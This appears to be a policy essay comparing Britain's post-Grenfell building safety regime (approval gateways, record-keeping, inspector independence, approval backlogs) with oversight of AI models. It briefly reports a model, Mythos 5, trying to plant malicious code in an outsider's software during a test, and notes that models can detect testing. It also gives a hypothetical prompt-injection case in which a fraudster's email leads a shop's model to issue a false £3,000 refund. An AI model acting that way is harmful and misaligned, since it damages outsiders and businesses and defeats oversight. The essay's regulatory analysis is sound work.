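| | Records | Incidents | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models document training and testing, and inform firms that build on the model | Developers of the models with the most serious risks report serious incidents "without undue delay" | EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026 |
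| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories keep model documentation for ten years after release | A first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Companies should promote a culture in which staff can raise risks without retaliation |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Safety staff have protection from retaliation, and large developers must offer an anonymous channel |

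The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Firms further down the chain have few comparable duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most modifications use a tiny fraction of that. The AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses such as hiring also place duties on the firms using the system, but these rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

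The incident rules are also narrower than aviation's. Most of California's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Mythos 5's attempt in July 2026 to plant malicious code in an outsider's software would probably not have qualified. An airline would have to report an equally serious near miss, and regulators would learn more if AI companies had to as well.

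### An example: a model that can send email and spend money

Suppose a regulator approves a model for answering questions in a chat window. In its evidence, the developer assumes that a person will read each answer before anyone acts on it. An online furniture shop then hires a consultancy to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) using 20,000 old customer-service conversations. The shop also lets the model read and send email and issue refunds.

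Access to payments is a major change because a person no longer stands between the model's answer and its consequences. Access to email is also a major change because anyone who knows the shop's address can now send the model text, including instructions disguised as a complaint.

Fine-tuning is harder to classify, but building law offers a guide. Replacing a construction product with one in a lower fire class is a major change, while using one in the same class or higher is usually only notifiable. The consultancy could repeat the developer's safety tests on the altered model. The change would be notifiable if the results were at least as good as before, and major if they were worse or nobody ran the tests. Because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, a cautious regulator might treat all fine-tuning as major until it had more experience. Among later changes, rewording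 the greeting would be recordable, raising the refund limit from £50 to £60 would be notifiable, and raising it to £5,000 would be major.

The shop should apply for approval, even though it hired a consultancy, because it decided what the system would do. The consultancy should sign for the fine-tuning. The developer must warn the shop before updating the underlying model, since an update replaces part of the approved system without the shop doing anything.

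The record should include:

- the exact version of the model and the fine-tuning data, with its source
- test results from before and after, including failures
- every account the system can reach and every spending limit
- the assumptions behind the approval
- who agreed to each change, and any advice against it
- a log of what the system did, and how to shut it off

Suppose a fraudster's email causes the model to refund £3,000 for a sofa that nobody bought, and the bookkeeper stops the payment. The shop has lost nothing, but it should still tell the developer and the regulator, because the same email might work against the developer's other customers. Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor California's frontier law would currently require the shop to report the changes or the near miss.

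No regulator could review every such case. The Building Safety Regulator made 403 building control decisions in those 12 weeks to November, and a popular model may have many thousands of business customers. Approving a standard setup would be more practical, perhaps one with low spending limits and a person signing off larger payments. Customers who stayed within it would only need to keep records, much as a builder does when swapping products within an approved specification.

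### Where AI fits badly

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and change them. After that, no owner controls all the copies. This is manageable in ordinary commercial use, because a company that runs a downloaded model can be its accountable person, as it would be for a rented one. But duties attached to deployment won't restrain an anonymous user who wants to cause harm, and the developer can't recall the copies. Regulation therefore has to focus much more on the decision to publish. Someone will probably remove the model's safeguards after release, so the developer should first test what it can do without them.

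A training record doesn't show how a model works in the way that drawings show how a building is put together, so the developer still has to rely on tests. But much of the golden thread's everyday value is simpler. An owner can use it to look up what is in the building, who changed it and where else the same faulty door might be. A record of model versions can serve the same purpose for AI. Developers also have an advantage over building owners, because they can keep an exact copy of an old model and run it again after an incident, whereas the Grenfell investigators had to work with burnt panels.

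Companies will also object that full records would reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to defeat the safeguards. Manufacturers raised a similar objection with Hackitt. She accepted that individual product test details were commercially sensitive, but wanted test houses to give the regulator annual totals of passes and failures. She also wanted access to digital building records to be restricted, so that a maintenance worker would see only the parts needed for the job. AI records could work similarly, with the regulator able to see the full file, customers the known limits and relevant failures, and the public a summary. California already lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, provided they describe the reasons and keep the unredacted version for five years. Keeping it helps only if a regulator has the power to demand it and staff who can understand it.

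## Approval gateways, independent oversight and enforcement

Under the rules in force when contractors refurbished Grenfell Tower, a builder could start work while the council was still checking the plans, and could change them completely after the council had approved them. If the council missed its deadline, the plans passed automatically. People sometimes moved into new flats before anyone had issued a completion certificate. Hackitt proposed the three gateways so that a project would wait for the regulator's decision.

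### What happens at each gateway

Gateway 1 comes at the planning stage, when changing a design still costs little. The applicant explains how fire engines will reach the building. The regulator comments on the application, but the local planning authority decides whether to approve it. Hackitt wanted the same check on new buildings nearby, since a badly placed one can block fire engines' access.

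Gateway 2 comes before construction. The applicant must show that the detailed design meets the building regulations and that the team can control changes and keep records. The Building Safety Regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and 8 weeks for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to a longer period. Starting without approval is an offence. If the regulator misses the deadline, the applicant can ask the Secretary of State to decide, but still can't start work in the meantime.

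At Gateway 3, when the building is complete, the applicant must show that it matches the approved design. Nobody may move in until the regulator issues a certificate, which should take up to 8 weeks. Gateways 2 and 3 began in October 2023, when the regulator became the building control authority for higher-risk buildings (Building Safety Regulator, 2025).

Gateways work partly because waiting is expensive. A developer who has borrowed to buy land pays interest for every week of delay, and so has a strong reason to get the application right first time. But delays caused by the regulator cost careful developers just as much.

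### Why a client should not choose its inspector

Gateways would achieve little if clients could choose a lenient regulator, as they could under the old system. A client could hire either the council's building control team or a private firm called an approved inspector. Hackitt thought this arrangement was unique in British regulation. The operator of a chemical plant, for example, can't choose who inspects it.

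Hackitt accepted that competition had improved the building control service. It had also given inspectors a reason to be lenient with their customers, because one who insisted on reopening a wall might not get the next job. Some private inspectors worked so closely with the design team that they were helping to produce what they were supposed to check. They also had no enforcement powers, so if a builder refused to fix a fault, they had to hand the case to the council, which had never worked on the project.

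Council teams competed with private inspectors for work and also worried about losing it. At Grenfell the council was the inspector, so banning private firms would not have been enough. Hackitt wanted to stop clients from choosing their own inspectors. Private inspectors could still advise a client or lend staff to the regulator, but not both on the same building.

Parliament adopted this for higher-risk buildings. Hackitt had wanted it for smaller blocks of flats as well, but their developers can still choose. The government later asked her to chair a panel on whether to remove commercial interest from building control, as FPA's *The government has released the Terms of Reference* describes. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026) found conflicts of interest, fragmentation and uneven capacity, much the same diagnosis Hackitt had made eight years earlier. The UK government accepted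 the panel's diagnosis in its *Building control independent panel report government response* (2026).

The problem was that builders could choose who inspected their work, not simply that they paid for inspection. Hackitt wanted them to keep paying, through fees that covered the regulator's full costs, but a builder who disliked the regulator's decision would be unable to go to another inspector.

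### Stronger penalties

Formal enforcement had become rare. Hackitt cited research by the councils' building control body suggesting that cases had fallen by about 75% in ten years. Magistrates often imposed minimal fines, and nobody could prosecute more than two years after completion, even though a missing fire barrier can stay hidden behind a wall for decades.

The Building Safety Act introduced compliance notices, which order a builder to fix a breach by a set date, and stop notices, which halt the work. Ignoring either can lead to two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Authorities can now order defective work to be removed up to ten years after completion, instead of one. Residents have 15 years to sue over a new home that is unfit to live in, and 30 years if it was finished before the law changed in June 2022.

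It is too early to tell whether these penalties deter anyone. In November 2026 the Building Safety Regulator was still only promising to publish enforcement figures. The Grenfell case has also moved slowly. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reported that police had sent prosecutors files on 20 companies and 54 individuals. The prosecutors have promised charging decisions by June 2027, ten years after the fire. A contractor tempted to cut corners might reasonably conclude that any punishment is a long way off.

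### The queue at Gateway 2

The regulator soon fell behind. FPA's *FOI reveals number of Gateway 2 applications approved by BSR* covers almost all of the first year, when the regulator received 1,018 applications, approved 146 and rejected 25. The outcome of the rest was unknown, so the widely quoted 14% approval rate mostly reflected a lack of decisions.

The Building Safety Regulator had received 2,108 applications by March 2025, and almost half were still awaiting an outcome, according to FIS (2025), a construction trade body. The regulator had approved 31% of those that had reached an outcome, and only 23% of those for new buildings. It had met the legal time limit in 45% of cases overall, but only 2% of cases involving cladding repairs and similar work.

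Waits for new buildings were at their worst in mid-2025. Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026) puts the median at 43 weeks, while Housing Today reported a figure of more than 51 weeks for that July. They have fallen a long way since, though they remain over the limit:

| Period | New buildings (weeks) | Cladding repairs (weeks) | Source |
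|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 12 | 8 | – |
| January–March 2025 | 36 (average) | – | FIS |
| August 2025 | 43 | – | Specification Online |
| November 2025 | – | 44 | Building Safety Regulator |
| April–June 2026 | 22 | 35 | Building Safety Regulator |
| Reported 1 October 2026 | – | 33 | Loc |
| 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 20 | 32 | Building Safety Regulator |

In June 2026, Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026) reported that in the 12 weeks to 30 May the regulator had dealt with applications covering 14,928 homes and received new ones covering 13,964. The backlog was therefore shrinking, but the headline was wrong about approvals, because the regulator approved only 9,499 homes in that period.

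Recent approval rates also look better than they should because the regulator leaves out applications that it returned as invalid or that the applicant withdrew. These were included as failures in the 31% figure from 2025. Between April and June 2026 the regulator approved 33 of the 37 new-build applications it decided, or 89%. Including the 17 invalid or withdrawn applications lowers the rate to 61%, which is still a big improvement on 23%. For refurbishment inside existing blocks, the same adjustment lowers the approval rate from 73% to about 32%.

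Cladding repairs have been the slowest to improve. The regulator blames old cases for keeping the median high. Applications submitted in 2026 have taken 22 to 26 weeks, still about three times the legal limit. Loc reported that government programmes were monitoring 4,697 blocks for possible repairs, 12% more than in January.

Delays to cladding repairs are themselves a safety problem because, unlike with a new tower, people are already living behind the dangerous cladding. *The Building Safety Regulator* (2025), a report by the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, examined the delays. The committee's chair, Baroness Taylor, called the new regulator "necessary and welcome" but the scale of the delays "unacceptable", according to City AM's *Building Safety Regulator delays ‘unacceptable’, say peers*. The committee also warned that the government might miss its target of 1.5 million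 new homes by 2029.

### Staff, applications and standards

The government blamed poor applications. *High Rise Flats*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Dixon, 2025), said that handling times depended primarily on application quality. This was partly true. The Lords committee found that many applicants made basic errors or couldn't show how they had considered fire and structural safety, as FMJ reported. The regulator says that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster.

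But poor applications don't explain why good ones took so long. Between April and June 2026, the regulator took a median of 22 weeks to approve a new-build application and 6 weeks to reject one, though the 6-week figure is unreliable because it is based on only four rejections.

Staffing and organisation probably explain more. In August 2025 the regulator set up an Innovation Unit for new buildings, which brought building inspectors, engineers and fire specialists into its own teams. The median wait roughly halved within a year, under the same law. Cladding repairs got their own improvement plan only in April 2026, and waits there are still longer. The comparison is imperfect because applicants were also learning, and repairing an old wall raises different problems from designing a new one. The regulator still depends heavily on outsiders. By June 2026, 152 of its own staff had worked on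 applications, compared with 493 people from other organisations.

Unclear standards made both problems worse. Specification Online's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (2025) reports that the committee found applicants lacked clear guidance on how to demonstrate safety. In June 2026, 32 months after Gateway 2 opened, the regulator published new guidance on the detail it expected and on common shortfalls. Such guidance is especially important under outcome-based rules, because applicants who have to guess what evidence will satisfy the regulator will often guess wrong, and their applications then look inadequate.

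Hackitt expected the gateways to speed up building, because more care at the start would mean fewer mistakes to correct later. Some people feared the gateways would slow it down, she wrote, but there was "every reason to believe that the opposite will be true". So far she has been wrong about the start of projects. Nobody can yet check whether fewer mistakes will save time later, because no new tower approved at Gateway 2 has reached Gateway 3. Builders are now working on 24,689 homes in such projects. Gateway 3 decisions, nearly all on smaller jobs, took a median of 21 weeks in autumn 2026. If decisions on the new towers take as long, finished flats will stand empty for months.

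### A single regulator and the Rubin review

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the reforms had not gone far enough, and called for one regulator to cover the whole construction industry, including product testing. In its *Progress report September 2026* (2026), the UK government accepted this recommendation in principle, with two exceptions. It doesn't want the regulator to test and certify products or issue certificates of compliance, because the regulator would then have to oversee its own work. Instead, it has proposed requiring private certifiers to hold a licence from the regulator and follow a statutory code.

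That objection is reasonable, but manufacturers still choose who certifies their products. Licensing gives certifiers a reason not to be lenient with customers, but only if the regulator is willing to revoke licences.

Edwin Coe's *The Government's Third Progress Report on the Grenfell Tower Inquiry* (2026) describes the regulations that moved the Building Safety Regulator out of the HSE on 27 January 2026, as a first step towards a single regulator. The UK government expects to introduce legislation for the full merger between 2027 and 2029 and to set up the single regulator in 2028 or 2029.

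Section 162 of the *Building Safety Act 2022* requires an independent review of how well the regime works. Professor Jennifer Rubin is leading it, and her call for evidence runs from 7 December 2026 to 17 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026). She will consider the gateways, the definition of a higher-risk building and whether the costs are proportionate to the risk. For her first assessment, due by March 2027, she will have plenty of evidence about delay but very little about whether the new towers are safer. Her final report is due by September.

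### Who can stop the release of an AI model

Developers don't need a regulator's approval to release a frontier model in Britain or the United States. The UK AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but only by agreement with the companies. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before release. China comes closer to a gateway, because companies there must pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public. Those checks focus largely on political and other prohibited content.

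American developers have made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies will choose their own auditors, as builders chose their inspectors, and will do so before knowing the standards. Experience at Gateway 2 suggests publishing the standards first.

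Two developers have gone further by letting outside assessors work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations will publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

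This is an improvement on approved inspectors, who had no comparable freedom to publish what they found. Anthropic likened its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't remove them. METR has access to two competing companies because both agreed to it, and a harsh report could put that access at risk. It would be better for a regulator to assign the assessors and charge the developers a fee, as Hackitt proposed for buildings.

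The assessors also have no power to stop a release. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that, under a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part of the bill, one that would have overridden some state laws.

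The burden of proof matters a great deal because the evidence about AI risks is uncertain. At a gateway, the developer has to show that a model is acceptably safe and cannot release it if the evidence is unclear. Under Anthropic's bill, the release would go ahead if the evidence were unclear.

### Twelve weeks in a fast-moving industry

A 12-week review is short compared with the years it takes to build a tower, but it can be longer than the gap between AI releases. Meta (October 2026) introduced its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* on 12 October. By 9 November it had added a cheaper one, Muse Ember, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) covered in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*. If each release had needed a 12-week review, Meta would have submitted Muse Ember a third of the way through Muse Wonder's review, or a fifth of the way through if reviews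 took the 20 weeks they actually take for new buildings.

A regulator wouldn't need to treat Ember and Muse Wonder alike. Ember scored lower on Artificial Analysis's index, so a short check that it added no new dangers might be enough. The regulator could reserve full reviews for models clearly more capable than any the developer has released before. Safety fixes should go through at once and be reviewed afterwards, to avoid the kind of delays that held up cladding repairs.

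Release is also too late for some checks. A release gateway wouldn't cover the test in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an outsider's software. A closer equivalent of Gateway 2 would be an approval before a developer connects a powerful new model to the internet or lets it work unsupervised inside the company. The equivalent of Gateway 3 would then come before public release.

### Licensing and competition between countries

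The best argument for licensing is that it would make all competitors wait for approval. A developer that spends three extra months on safety now may lose customers to one that doesn't, much as careful builders lost contracts to cheaper ones. If neither can release without approval, the careful developer loses less business. There would also be few full reviews. The Building Safety Regulator makes about 400 Gateway 2 decisions in 12 weeks, while a handful of frontier AI developers might produce a few dozen major models in a year.

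But a licensing body would need experts whom the companies also want to hire, and standards that scientists haven't yet agreed on. Without those standards, it might block harmless models or approve dangerous ones because their paperwork was complete. Large companies can also withstand a long wait for approval better than small ones can. Firms also rush to act before new rules take effect. Before a levy on new housing began on 1 October 2026, monthly applications to the Building Safety Regulator rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to 6 in October. AI developers could likewise rush to release models before a licensing law took effect.

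Unlike a property developer building in England, an AI company can avoid national approval rules by launching elsewhere first. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Time is money* (2026) reports evidence from companies in several industries that had launched products abroad because British regulators were slow. If Britain alone required licences, it would probably get some models later and have little effect on the race between AI developers.

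An American licence would do much more, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in the United States and compete most directly with each other. Chinese developers would remain outside it, and some publish their models' weights for anyone to download. International agreement is still weak. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that six countries and ten companies had promised outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call.

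The case for a licence is therefore strongest in the United States, and for the few models that are much more capable than those already available. Requiring a licence for a model no better than one that anyone can download from abroad would delay its developer without keeping the capability from anyone.
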